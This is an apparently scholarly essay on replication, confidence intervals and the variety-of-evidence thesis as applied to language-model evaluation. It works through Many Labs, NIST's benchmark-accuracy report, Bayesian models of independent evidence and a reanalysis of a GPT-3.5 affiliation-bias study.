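Changing the stimuli makes a failed replication harder to interpret. If the effect disappears, the original researchers can say that the new materials were unsuitable. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) made this complaint about conceptual replications, and Monin and Oppenheimer, who favor new stimuli, agree. Pashler and Harris (2012) add that researchers who get a positive result with a changed procedure are likely to publish it as support for the original finding. Those who get a negative result are likely to blame the change and move on, so a false finding can gain support for years.

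Many Labs shows how repeating a study with nearly identical materials limits the possible explanations for a different result. Carter, Ferguson and Hassin had reported that a glimpse of the American flag moved Americans towards conservative views. Many Labs found no such effect. In their commentary, Carter, Ferguson and Hassin accepted that their result had not replicated, but suggested that the flag's political associations might have changed in the four years since their study. They also noted that participants had done other experiments in the same session, some of which mentioned the United States. Many Labs could check whether those experiments had interfered by looking at the 421 people who had done the flag experiment first, and found no effect among them either. If Many Labs had also changed the photographs and the questionnaire, there would have been more possible explanations and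 fewer ways to test them.

A direct replication can also show that the original evidence was weak. The psychologist Simone Schnall had argued that repeating a study can show whether a method is reliable but not much about whether a phenomenon exists. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Replication controversies* (2014) that the two are connected, because a result is not strong evidence if the method that produced it gives highly variable results. He cites a study by Nosek and colleagues in which political moderates seemed to judge shades of grey more accurately than people with extreme views. The effect vanished when the researchers repeated the study with 1,300 people. Song's ranking of review methods similarly failed to replicate consistently, holding in one run out of three.

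However, a replication can repeat a stimulus word for word and still change the test. Another Many Labs experiment asked people how much television they watched, using a response scale with either low or high numbers. The scales came from a German study of 1983, when people watched slightly over two hours a day on average. On the high scale, the lowest option covered anything below about 2.5 hours and the top one anything above 4.5. Schwarz and Strack, who had worked on the original study, objected that Americans in 2013 watched more than five hours on average, so both scales were now low. Klein and colleagues replied that most of their participants were students, who watch less, and that the effect was almost exactly the same size as in the original (0.51 standard deviations against 0.50). The objection is sound in principle, but these data gave it little support.

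### Does Machery dissolve the dispute?

Machery thinks the argument about direct and conceptual replication rests on a confusion. The term "conceptual replication" covers both drawing new stimuli from the original population, which he counts as replication, and changing what the experiment tests, which he counts as extension. On his account, a study with new participants and a study with new stimuli serve the same purpose, but each resamples a different component of the experiment. Neither is better in general, and researchers should resample whichever components they treat as random.

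This clears up part of the dispute. Monin and Oppenheimer could praise Many Labs and still want more because the project had resampled people, and they regarded situations as a random factor too. It also answers the complaint about excuses, which are easier to make when nobody has specified the population. Suppose the evaluator of the arithmetic test states in advance that the 72% applies to any problem about bills, recipes or journeys that takes no more than three steps. If someone else writes 100 such problems and the model gets only 58% right, the evaluator cannot easily dismiss them as the wrong kind.

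Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that Machery's resampling account of replication overlooks a deeper disagreement about values and the distribution of research resources. An evaluator who can collect 500 answers, for example, has to choose between asking 100 questions five times and asking 500 questions once, and calling both resampling doesn't determine which is better. Fletcher and colleagues also see little difference between Machery's account and an existing one that classifies replications by their function. Matarese (2022), in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, goes further and calls the account a misleading "semantic shift", because she sees deep reasons for the distinction Machery tries to remove.

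The line between replication and extension is also hard to draw because populations of stimuli seldom have clear boundaries. A question about mortgage interest might or might not count as everyday arithmetic, and adding such questions is a replication only if they do count. Otherwise it is an extension. Decisions like this can affect conclusions about a whole field. Halina (2021), in *Replications in Comparative Psychology*, applies Machery's account to research on whether other primates understand what others think and concludes that genuine replications are common there, but a reviewer who defined the populations more narrowly would find fewer.

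### One score, two margins of error

NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as a fixed factor, from generalized accuracy, which treats them as a random one. The same average can estimate both, but each needs its own confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in a set share of cases, typically 95%.

Suppose that, in a simplified version of the arithmetic test, the model always gets the same 72 questions right and the same 28 wrong. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 72%, and more runs wouldn't change that, so the confidence interval has zero width. Its accuracy on everyday arithmetic in general is less certain, because another 100 questions might have included more or fewer that it can't solve. The standard error for this broader accuracy is usually calculated by dividing the standard deviation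 of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Here the resulting 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 81%.

Evaluators often use that calculation without specifying which accuracy they mean. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that the calculation is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Which accuracy is meant can change the result of a comparison between models. Suppose a second model always solves the same 72 questions and three more. It is certainly better on this benchmark, but the three extra questions are weak evidence that it is better in general. If the two models were equally good in general, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time.

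The publication also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, then calculates the chance of a correct answer from the two. It treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Its intervals for generalized accuracy are narrower than those from simple averages, but it needs more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

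A score that stays steady across repeated runs can still be misleading. Models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. Across repeated runs, their answers to a given table question were more consistent than their answers to a given argument question. But their performance varied more between table questions than between argument questions. An evaluator who only repeated the runs would therefore find the table score steadier, even though it depends more on which questions are in the set.

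NIST also found that on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the difficulty question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. New questions written to match old ones may therefore not be equally hard for a model, even if they look equally hard to the people who wrote them.

Some evaluators treat prompts as a random factor. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares models' answers under several conditions, including with and without search, and gives each prompt its own random baseline because the same prompts recur in every condition. These baselines account for some prompts being harder than others, but on their own they don't account for search helping with some prompts and hurting with others, a variation that would affect any prediction about new prompts.

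### Questions that nobody drew at random

Generalized accuracy treats the questions as a sample from a population, but benchmark designers rarely draw them from one. For example, there is no list of all everyday arithmetic problems to draw from. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that test prompts are generally not a random sample of real-world ones, and that the relevant distribution depends on how someone wants to use the model. They also found that models' results are correlated across prompts, partly because some prompts are similar in meaning or cause models to fail in the same way. Allowing for these correlations can change model rankings on major benchmarks.

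A change in what users ask can also reverse a ranking. Suppose half of the arithmetic questions in the benchmark are about splitting bills, and one model gets 90% of those right but only 54% of the rest. It scores 72% overall, ahead of another model that gets 70% right on both halves. If only one in ten of users' questions is about splitting bills, the first model will get about 58% of their questions right and the second 70%.

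Siska and colleagues are right about how benchmarks are made, but the lack of random sampling can't rule out all generalization, or psychology couldn't generalize either. Many Labs found its research teams through an online forum and a mailing list, and most of its samples were mainly students. It would still be odd to conclude that its 36 samples are no better than one. Fletcher and colleagues argue that Machery misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalizability and so allows too few generalizations. Researchers can have other reasons to expect a result to generalize, such as knowing what causes it or having seen it hold in varied conditions.

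Without random sampling, the interval of 63% to 81% for generalized accuracy is reasonable only for new questions that resemble the original 100 in the way those resemble one another. The interval accounts for chance in which questions of that kind the evaluator wrote, but not for differences between those questions and the ones users ask, so the uncertainty about performance in use is usually larger.

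The interval can also be wrong if the model trained on the test questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes a model's empirical error, its average on the test data, from its expected error, its average over the whole distribution of interest. Inferring expected error from empirical error requires, among other things, that the test data be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. In the earlier example of a contaminated test, the model could solve only about 60% of new problems, which is below the interval of 63% to 81%, even though the calculation treated the questions as a random factor.

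## Corroborative and independent evidence

Two results that agree are weaker evidence if one mistake could have produced both. Suppose the evaluator of the arithmetic test adds the sentence "Check your answer before you give it" to the template, and the model gets several more of the 100 questions right. A second run shows the same improvement, so luck is a poor explanation. But perhaps many of these questions contain an irrelevant number, and the new sentence helps only because checking makes the model less likely to use that number. The sentence would then have helped in both runs, but it might not help users whose questions contain no irrelevant numbers.

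### What the two terms mean

Here, a new result is corroborative if it agrees with an earlier one but could be wrong for the same reason. It is independent, in the respect under discussion, if its possible errors are unconnected with those of the earlier result.

In other settings, "corroboration" often implies independence. Courts have traditionally required it to come from something other than the witness's own word. Someone who says that a neighbour corroborated their story usually means that the neighbour also saw what happened, not that the neighbour heard the story from them. A reader who learns that four more runs "corroborated" a finding may therefore give the agreement too much weight.

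Conditional probability makes the difference exact. P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A is true. Let H be the hypothesis that the new sentence helps with everyday arithmetic in general, and let E₁ and E₂ be two results that show an improvement. To find out whether they share a source of error, suppose that H is false and ask whether E₁ makes E₂ more likely. If the results are independent,

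P(E₂ | E₁, not H) = P(E₂ | not H).

If the left side is larger, E₂ is only corroborative. A full definition of independence also requires the equality to hold when H is true, but agreement misleads people only when H is false.

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) presents the philosopher William Wimsatt's calculation showing why independence is valuable. If each of n methods has a probability p of misleading researchers, and the methods fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is pⁿ. Suppose any set of questions has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that produces a false improvement. The chance that three independently written sets all contain such a flaw is 0.8%, whereas running a single set three times leaves the chance at 20%.

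### Independent of which error?

No two results are independent in every respect, so a claim of independence has to specify the source of error it applies to. The table compares four ways of getting a second result for the arithmetic test.

| Second result | Luck in sampling | Template | Questions | Scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New run, same questions and template | Independent | Shared | Shared | Shared |
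| Same replies, different scoring program | Shared | Shared | Shared | Independent |
| Same questions, new template | Independent | Independent | Shared | Shared |
| New questions, same template | Independent | Shared | Independent, if they have no flaw in common | Shared |

In 2011, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Another team, ICARUS, could check the result with its own detector, but it used the same neutrino beam from CERN. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) describes the two measurements as partially independent. A problem with the beam could have affected both, but a defect in OPERA's detector would not have affected the ICARUS measurement. The official explanation of the anomaly was a defect in OPERA's detector.

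Repeated runs of an evaluation also have this mixed status. If the evaluator already knew that the questions contained traps, an improvement in one run would not change the odds of an improvement in the next, because the model samples new tokens each time. The results depend on each other only because the evaluator doesn't know whether there are traps. A first improvement is evidence that there are, which raises the odds of a second. For the same reason, five answers to one question are not five separate observations of how well a model does arithmetic.

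### Three explanations of one result

A small calculation shows how much each kind of result can contribute. Suppose there are only three possible explanations: the new sentence helps with everyday arithmetic in general, it helps only because of something peculiar to these 100 questions (a stimulus artifact), or it doesn't help and the result was luck. Before the first run, the evaluator gives these explanations probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

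A run counts as positive if the new template beats the old one by at least three points. If there is a general effect, a run is positive with probability 0.9. The probability is the same if there is a stimulus artifact, because every run includes the questions that cause it. If the sentence doesn't help, the probability is 0.1.

Bayes's theorem gives the updated probabilities. The evaluator multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed result under that explanation, then divides by the total. One positive run gives products of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.03, which add up to 0.66. Dividing by 0.66 gives the second row of this table:

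| Evidence so far | General effect | Stimulus artifact | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One positive run | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Five positive runs | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Five positive runs and one positive result with fresh questions | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The repeated runs make luck a very unlikely explanation, but they can't distinguish a general effect from an artifact. A positive run has a probability of 0.9 under either explanation, so the odds stay at 4 to 3 in favor of the general effect. The probability of a general effect therefore can't exceed 4/7, or about 0.57, however many positive runs there are.

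New questions change the ratio because they are unlikely to contain the old traps. If the improvement came from those traps, a test with new questions would be positive only by chance, with probability 0.1. After five runs of the old questions, one positive result on new questions therefore raises the probability of a general effect to 0.923. After a single run of the old questions, it would have raised the probability to 0.915, so the other four runs added little.

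The definition of independence leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the sentence has no general effect, leaving the artifact and luck equally likely. A run of the old questions then has a 0.5 probability of being positive, which rises to 0.82 if an earlier run was positive. For the fresh questions, the probability is 0.1 whether or not the earlier run was positive.

The starting probabilities are a matter of judgement, and repeated runs can't resolve a disagreement about them. A sceptic who starts with 0.2 for the general effect and 0.5 for the artifact will give the general effect a probability of 0.29 after five positive runs, compared with the evaluator's 0.57. The positive result with fresh questions raises the sceptic's probability to 0.78. A negative result would have lowered the evaluator's to 0.13.

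### Fresh questions with an old flaw

The probability of a general effect rises to 0.92 only if the new questions are free of the old flaw. If the same person writes them in the same style and includes just as many traps, they are only corroborative with respect to that flaw. The artifact then makes a positive result as likely as before, at 0.9, and the probability of a general effect stays at 0.57.

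Often the evaluator won't know whether the flaw has carried over to the new questions. If there is an even chance that it has, the probability of a positive result under the artifact is 0.5, halfway between 0.9 (if it has) and 0.1 (if it hasn't). The probability of a general effect then rises to 0.71. How different the new questions look is a poor guide to the chance that the flaw has carried over. Questions about train timetables may look nothing like questions about recipes and still contain irrelevant numbers, while two recipe questions may look alike even though only one contains them.

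### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science call the principle behind this example the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, a body of evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly the more diverse it is. Franklin and Howson made a Bayesian case for varying experiments in 1984, and Howson, Urbach and Earman later defended similar arguments. Wayne (1995), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, explains that these arguments treat two pieces of evidence as similar if learning one makes the other much more probable. When the hypothesis H guarantees both results, Bayes's theorem gives

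P(H | E₁, E₂) = P(H) / [P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁)].

The last term measures how strongly someone who has seen the first result should expect the second. If it is close to 1, dividing by it changes almost nothing. The lower it is, the more the second result raises the probability of H.

This explains the figures in the arithmetic example, although there the general effect makes each positive result only 90% likely. After one positive run, the probability of another is 0.864, so a second positive run raises the probability of the general effect from 0.545 to 0.545 × 0.9 / 0.864, or 0.568. The probability of an improvement on fresh questions is only 0.536, so seeing one instead raises the probability of the general effect to 0.545 × 0.9 / 0.536, or 0.915.

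One difficulty Wayne raises is that surprising results can support a theory more strongly than varied ones. In November 1974, physicists at two accelerators independently discovered the same new particle, the J/ψ. The two results were highly correlated, but because nobody had expected the particle, they supported the electroweak model of subatomic forces more strongly than a wide range of unsurprising measurements did. "Other things being equal" must therefore include the results being about equally surprising beforehand.

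The other difficulty is that the formula takes judgements of similarity as given. Before Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, physicists reasonably thought of light and electricity as different kinds of phenomena, and afterwards they saw them as closely related. Wayne thinks a Bayesian account is incomplete until it explains how such judgements depend on theory. Similarly, evaluators need some idea of what might have caused the improvement before they can say whether a new set of questions differs from the old one in a way that matters.

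Collins (1984), in *When Do Scientists Prefer to Vary their experiments?*, replied to Franklin and Howson that scientists sometimes prefer repetition, and are right to. At the start of an investigation, or after a surprising result, they want to know whether there is a phenomenon at all. In the arithmetic example, a positive result with fresh questions would settle this as well as a repeated run would, but a negative one would not. Suppose the initial probabilities are 0.8 for luck, 0.12 for the general effect and 0.08 for the artifact. After a positive first run and a negative result with fresh questions, the probability of luck is 0.49 and that of the artifact is 0.44. The evaluator can't tell whether the improvement was confined to the old questions or never existed, and running the old questions again is the natural way to find out.

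Collins also argued that researchers can disagree about whether two experiments are the same. In the 1970s dispute over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, one side could reject the other's refutation by denying that the two experiments were the same.

### A source that answers at random

The variety-of-evidence thesis has counterexamples. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that two positive reports from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than one report from each of two independent instruments. They repeated the argument in a book the following year.

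Each instrument in their model is either fully reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or fully unreliable. An unreliable instrument reports positive with a fixed probability a, whatever the truth is, as if it were tossing a weighted coin. Let r be the probability that an instrument is reliable. Using one instrument twice is better than using two instruments when

(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2.

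This happens when the instrument is probably unreliable and unreliable instruments seldom report positive. For example, if a and r are both 0.2, the left side is 0.64. In a simplified version of the model that Claveau uses, a hypothesis that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.69 after one positive report. A second positive report from the same instrument raises it to 0.88, but one from a different instrument raises it only to 0.84. In Bovens and Hartmann's own example, where the instrument detects only a likely consequence of the hypothesis, the figures are 0.80 and 0.77.

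The reason is that repetition tests the instrument. An unreliable instrument would report positive twice in a row only 4% of the time, so two positive reports raise the probability that the instrument is reliable from 0.20 to 0.76. When the two reports come from separate instruments, the probability that at least one is reliable reaches only 0.67.

### A source with a fixed bias

The counterexample works because an unreliable instrument will eventually give conflicting results. Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like this. He imagines an economist who calculates the correlation between the length of unemployment benefits and the unemployment rate across several countries, then runs the same command again on the same data. The correlation might be a poor guide to whether long benefits cause unemployment, because something else could affect both. But the computer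 will give the same number every time, so nobody would trust the conclusion more after the second run.

He makes the same point about OPERA. If the team had rerun the experiment with exactly the same equipment and got the same result, other physicists would probably have been unmoved, because they suspected a systematic error, which would have affected the new measurement too.

Claveau changes one assumption in the model. An unreliable source no longer answers at random but has a fixed bias, so it reports either positive every time or negative every time. The parameter a is now the probability that an unreliable source is biased towards positive reports. With a and r at 0.2 and a hypothesis that starts at 0.5, the two models compare as follows:

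| Evidence | Unreliable source answers at random | Unreliable source has a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| One positive report | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two positive reports from one source | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| One positive report from each of two independent sources | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If a source's bias is fixed, its second report adds nothing, because it could not have differed from the first. Under this assumption, two independent sources are always better than one, provided there is some chance that they are reliable.

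A repeated evaluation has both kinds of error. Luck behaves like Bovens and Hartmann's random instrument, so five positive runs almost eliminated it as an explanation. A stimulus artifact is much closer to Claveau's fixed bias, because it recurs whenever the evaluation reuses the same questions.

The match with Claveau's model isn't perfect, because an artifact might not appear in every run. The 4-to-3 ratio stayed fixed only because the artifact and the general effect were equally likely to produce a positive run. If the artifact produced positive runs 80% of the time rather than 90%, five positive runs would raise the probability of a general effect to 0.71. If it produced them 99% of the time, that probability would fall from 0.52 after one positive run to 0.45 after five. This could happen with memorised answers, which a model may reproduce more steadily than answers it has to work out.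 Evaluators seldom know these rates well enough to use them, so they have little reason to treat a very steady result as evidence of a general effect.

### Partial independence and further exceptions

Most pairs of results have errors that are partly shared and partly independent. Claveau extended his model to cover these cases and found that more independence usually strengthens the support for a hypothesis but occasionally weakens it. The exceptions arise only when each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. In some of them, a second positive report lowers the probability of the hypothesis because it suggests that both sources are biased in the same direction.

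He suggested that the thesis might still hold for sources that people have reason to trust. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier (2019) showed that such trust is not enough. They distinguish variety in the sources from variety in what the sources report on, and they found that exceptions to the thesis for the second kind can occur even when the source is probably reliable.

Suppose a judge model looks for signs that another model is deceptive. Each sign appears in 30% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. The judge is 80% likely to be reliable, and if it isn't, it is equally likely to say yes to everything or no to everything. The prior probability of deception is 0.5. If the judge reports one sign, and reports it again when asked a second time, the probability of deception rises to 0.65. If it reports two different signs, the probability rises to 0.61. Both signs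 are uncommon even in deceptive models, so a judge that reports both is more likely to be saying yes to everything. An evaluator who varies the questions but keeps a scorer that may be unreliable can therefore end up with weaker evidence than they would expect from the variety.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2023) is somewhat more favourable to it. In their model, even reliable instruments make random errors, and biased ones still provide some information. The thesis still fails, but over a considerably smaller range of cases, and whether it fails depends on how reliable and biased instruments compare in their rates of false and true positives.

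None of this makes repetition a good test for stimulus artifacts. Whenever Claveau and Grenier compared sources with fully shared reliability to sources with fully independent reliability, all else equal, the independent sources gave stronger support.

### Eliminating rival explanations

Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong way to explain why varied evidence is valuable. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He wondered whether the unusual size and shape of the grains explained the movement, but pollen from other plants moved too. Powdered minerals also moved, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which counted against the idea that a vital force in living matter was responsible. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century,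 the physicist Jean Perrin could argue that the only good explanation left was movement within the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

These experiments were far from independent. Two tests with different kinds of pollen shared the liquid, the method of suspending the grains and nearly everything else, so many errors could have affected both. Each experiment was still worth doing because it ruled out an explanation that earlier ones had left open. On Schupbach's definition, a new test adds the right kind of diversity if the favoured hypothesis would explain a positive result well and a rival that earlier tests had not ruled out would explain a negative result well.

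He makes this precise with a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains a result e:

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)].

The measure runs from −1 to 1. If a test discriminates well, a positive result gives a figure close to 1 for the favoured hypothesis, and a negative result gives a figure close to 1 for its rival. After five positive runs of the arithmetic test, a positive result on new questions without traps would give 0.75 for the general effect, and a negative result would give 0.84 for the artifact. A sixth run of the old questions would give about zero for both, because a positive result would be equally likely under either explanation.

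Schupbach also shows that when a test rules out a rival hypothesis that is incompatible with the favoured one, the added support depends on how plausible the rival was at the start and how well it fitted the earlier results. The artifact in the arithmetic example was plausible and fitted all five runs, so ruling it out would add a lot of support. Ruling out a far-fetched explanation would add very little, however different the new test looked.

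In one case from biology, the rival explanation was correct. Early electron microscope images showed bag-shaped structures inside bacteria, which biologists called mesosomes. The structures appeared only when researchers prepared the samples in certain ways, which showed that the preparation was producing them. More images made with the original method would have shown mesosomes again.

This account gives better guidance on choosing stimuli than a general instruction to vary them. An evaluator who suspects traps should write questions without any, and one who suspects memorised answers should use problems the model can't have seen. The new questions can otherwise resemble the old ones. They would then be a replication on Machery's account if both sets represented the same population of everyday problems, but they are useful here because they can rule out traps or memorisation as the explanation.

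Rival explanations can both be true. The new sentence might help a little with all arithmetic and a lot with questions that contain traps. Schupbach allows explanations to compete even if both could be true, because either would be enough to explain the result. The arithmetic calculation excluded this possibility by assuming that exactly one explanation was correct. If both effects were real, the improvement would probably shrink with fresh questions rather than disappear, and a simple count of positive and negative results might not show the decrease.

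A more serious limit is that a test can eliminate only explanations that predict a different result than the favoured hypothesis does. If the evaluator never thinks of traps, the fresh questions may contain them too. Schupbach's formulas include a catch-all for explanations nobody has considered, and the favoured hypothesis can't approach certainty while the catch-all remains plausible.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts that the account fits Brownian motion but thinks it fails for many results from scientific models. Suppose several models of an epidemic predict that some measure will end it. Even if the measure works, that can't by itself explain why the models agree, because their predictions come from their assumptions. The explanation also has to include the claim that the models are adequate for the purpose, and Harris argues that the account can't support that claim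 when the models make incompatible assumptions about the real epidemic.

The objection doesn't affect most evaluations of language models, because the evaluator is experimenting on the system the claim is about. It matters when a language model stands in for something else. Tsai and Lai used language models as simulated consumers. If several models preferred the same product under many prompts, their agreement would be good evidence about the simulated consumers. It would be good evidence about real shoppers only if the models were also adequate stand-ins for them, and agreement among models trained on similar text is weak evidence of that.

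## Counting repeated answers as separate observations

Standard formulas for margins of error assume that observations are independent, but five answers to one question are all affected by that question's peculiarities. An evaluator who treats all 500 answers from the arithmetic test as independent will get a margin that is too narrow for a claim about everyday arithmetic in general. In one dispute about bias in peer review, correcting this mistake made a highly significant result non-significant.

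### Two kinds of variance

Between-stimulus variance is how much the expected result differs from one stimulus to another. Within-stimulus variance is how much the answers to one stimulus differ from run to run. Suppose the model always solves 67 of the 100 questions in the arithmetic test, never solves 23, and gets the other ten right half the time. It would average 72%, and its score would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs, as it did in the five runs.

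Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model gets a question right with probability p, its answers to that question have a variance of p(1 − p). This is zero for 90 of the questions and 0.25 for the other ten, so the within-stimulus variance averages 0.025. The 100 probabilities, each of them 1, 0 or 0.5, have a variance of 0.177, which is the between-stimulus variance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-stimulus share of the total:

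ICC = between-stimulus variance / (between-stimulus variance + within-stimulus variance)

Here the ICC is 0.177/0.202, or 0.88. If every question were equally hard for the model, the ICC would be 0, and asking an old question again would be as informative as asking a new one. If the model always did the same thing on each question, the ICC would be 1, and repeating a question would add no information.

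The ICC is also the correlation between two answers to the same randomly chosen question. If the model got the question right in one run, it has a 97% chance of getting it right in the next, compared with 9% if its first answer was wrong.

### The design effect and effective sample size

The average of m unconnected answers has a variance of V/m, where V is the variance of a single answer. When the answers share a stimulus, each one is also correlated with the m − 1 others, and the variance is larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

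design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With five answers per question and an ICC of 0.88, the design effect is 4.5. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect, here 500/4.5, or about 111. The 500 answers provide roughly as much information about everyday arithmetic as single answers to 111 different questions would.

Treating the 500 answers as separate gives a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 76%. With an effective sample size of 111, the interval is 64% to 80%. Benchmark accuracy concerns only these 100 questions, so only the variation between runs matters, and the right interval is about 71% to 73%. The first interval is therefore wrong for both purposes.

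Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, a term Stuart Hurlbert introduced in 1984. A researcher might fertilise one pond, leave another alone and take 50 water samples from each. That gives 100 samples but only one pond per treatment, so the researcher can't tell the effect of the fertiliser from an existing difference between the ponds.

### 225,000 verdicts on 30 abstracts

In *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model* (2024), von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues tested whether a language model would favour medical abstracts from prestigious universities. They asked ChatGPT to name ten top-tier, ten mid-tier and ten low-tier medical research universities, so that the tiers would reflect any bias in the model. They paired each of 30 abstracts with each of the 30 universities, which made 900 stimuli, and had GPT-3.5 decide 250 times whether to accept each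 stimulus.

The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts with a top-tier affiliation, 37.5% with a mid-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one. The researchers treated the 225,000 answers as separate observations, so even these small differences were highly significant, and they concluded that the model was biased towards top universities.

Gallo, Savage and Chen objected in a letter to the same journal and later published a full reanalysis with the statistician Michael Baiocchi, *Establishing best practices in large language model research* (Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024). They gave each abstract and each university a random baseline, to allow for some abstracts being better than others and some university names being more favourable.

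The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The odds of acceptance were 0.384/0.616, or 0.62, for the top tier and 0.375/0.625, or 0.60, for the middle tier, which gives a ratio of 1.04.

| Compared with the middle tier | All answers treated as separate | Random baselines for abstracts and universities |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 1.04 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.06), p < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), p = 0.27 |
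| Low tier | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), p = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), p = 0.36 |

Gallo and colleagues found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.69 between answers to the same stimulus. With 250 answers per stimulus, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.69, or about 173. Dividing 250 by 173 gives 1.45, so each set of 250 answers gave about as much information as one and a half independent answers, and all 225,000 gave about as much as 1,300.

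The exact figure depends on how one measures the ICC. Researchers who use this kind of model usually calculate it on the log-odds scale. If Gallo and colleagues did so, the ICC of the accept-or-reject answers themselves was probably nearer 0.5, which would make 250 answers count as about two independent ones. The conclusion would be much the same even with an ICC of 0.1, at which 250 answers would count as about ten.

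The team also examined data from their earlier study of medical diagnosis, which had compared five ways of prompting a model. The answers were still correlated across prompts, with an ICC of 0.73. The two tasks are too different for a comparison with 0.69 to show what rewording does, but the result shows that answers to differently worded prompts can be closely correlated. Researchers therefore can't assume that rewording a question produces a separate observation.

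### Why the odds ratio rose

The estimated effect grew from 1.04 in the original analysis to 1.07 in the reanalysis, but it was no longer significant. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the original analysis compares acceptance rates averaged over all the abstracts, while the reanalysis estimates how the odds change for a given abstract.

These differ when some abstracts are much stronger than others. Suppose a model accepts one abstract 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and a famous university doubles the odds for both. The rates rise to about 95% and 18%, so the average goes from 50% to 56%. The odds calculated from those averages rise by a factor of only 1.3. The higher ratio in the reanalysis is therefore not evidence that the model was more biased than the first analysis suggested.

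### Are repeated answers independent?

Von Wedel, Shay and Schaefer defended the original analysis in their reply to the first letter. According to Gallo and colleagues, the argument was that a model's answers to a repeated prompt might count as independent samples because of the model's complexity and randomness.

Counting repeated answers as separate observations can be right for a given stimulus. If GPT-3.5 accepts a certain abstract from a certain university 60% of the time, and each request starts a new conversation, one acceptance doesn't make the next more likely.

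But someone who wants to know how often the model accepts medical abstracts in general is in the same position as the evaluator who didn't know whether the arithmetic questions contained traps. A first acceptance suggests that the model tends to accept that particular abstract, so a second acceptance becomes more likely.

So the two sides were partly answering different questions. If the claim is only that GPT-3.5 accepted these 30 abstracts more often with these ten top-tier names than with these ten mid-tier names, the 225,000 answers are strong evidence. The gap of 0.9 percentage points is about 3.6 standard errors even in the original calculation, which overstates the uncertainty for that narrow claim. But "affiliation bias" is a claim about prestige, and readers will expect it to apply to other universities and abstracts. For that claim, Gallo and colleagues were right to reject the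 original analysis.

### Ten universities in each tier

The figure of 1.45 describes how much 250 answers add to an estimate of the overall acceptance rate. It is less accurate for the comparison between tiers, because every abstract appeared with all 30 universities. A strong abstract raised the acceptance rate of all three tiers, so most of the variation between abstracts cancelled out in that comparison.

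The peculiarities of individual universities did not average out. Suppose GPT-3.5 responded favorably to one top-tier name for a reason unrelated to prestige, such as a hospital of the same name that often appears in medical articles. This effect would have been present in all 7,500 answers involving that name, raising the top tier's acceptance rate. More repetitions would have measured the increase more precisely but would not have shown that it came from one name.

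With only ten names in a tier, a few such accidents can produce a noticeable difference. The p-value of 0.27 means that if prestige had no effect, two groups of ten universities would still differ at least this much about a quarter of the time. The universities also weren't a random sample. ChatGPT probably named the most famous ones that fitted each description, and these may not be typical of their tiers.

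Gallo and colleagues suggest that a calculation made in advance would have led the original team to include more abstracts. Adding universities would probably have helped more. If the true odds ratio is 1.07 and universities vary as much as the reanalysis implies, a study would need roughly 70 universities in each tier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Using more abstracts would matter if prestige helps some abstracts more than others, for example if it helps a borderline abstract but not an obviously excellent one. Random baselines don't account for this variation, so even the reanalysis's wider intervals may be too narrow for a claim about abstracts in general.

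### What the loss of significance means

Gallo and colleagues write that the results "reverse" to "no evidence of model bias", but this doesn't show that the model was unbiased. The interval of 0.95 to 1.22 is consistent with no effect, but also with one large enough to matter to authors. An abstract with a 37.5% chance of acceptance if it came from a mid-tier university could have a 36% to 42% chance if it came from a top-tier one.

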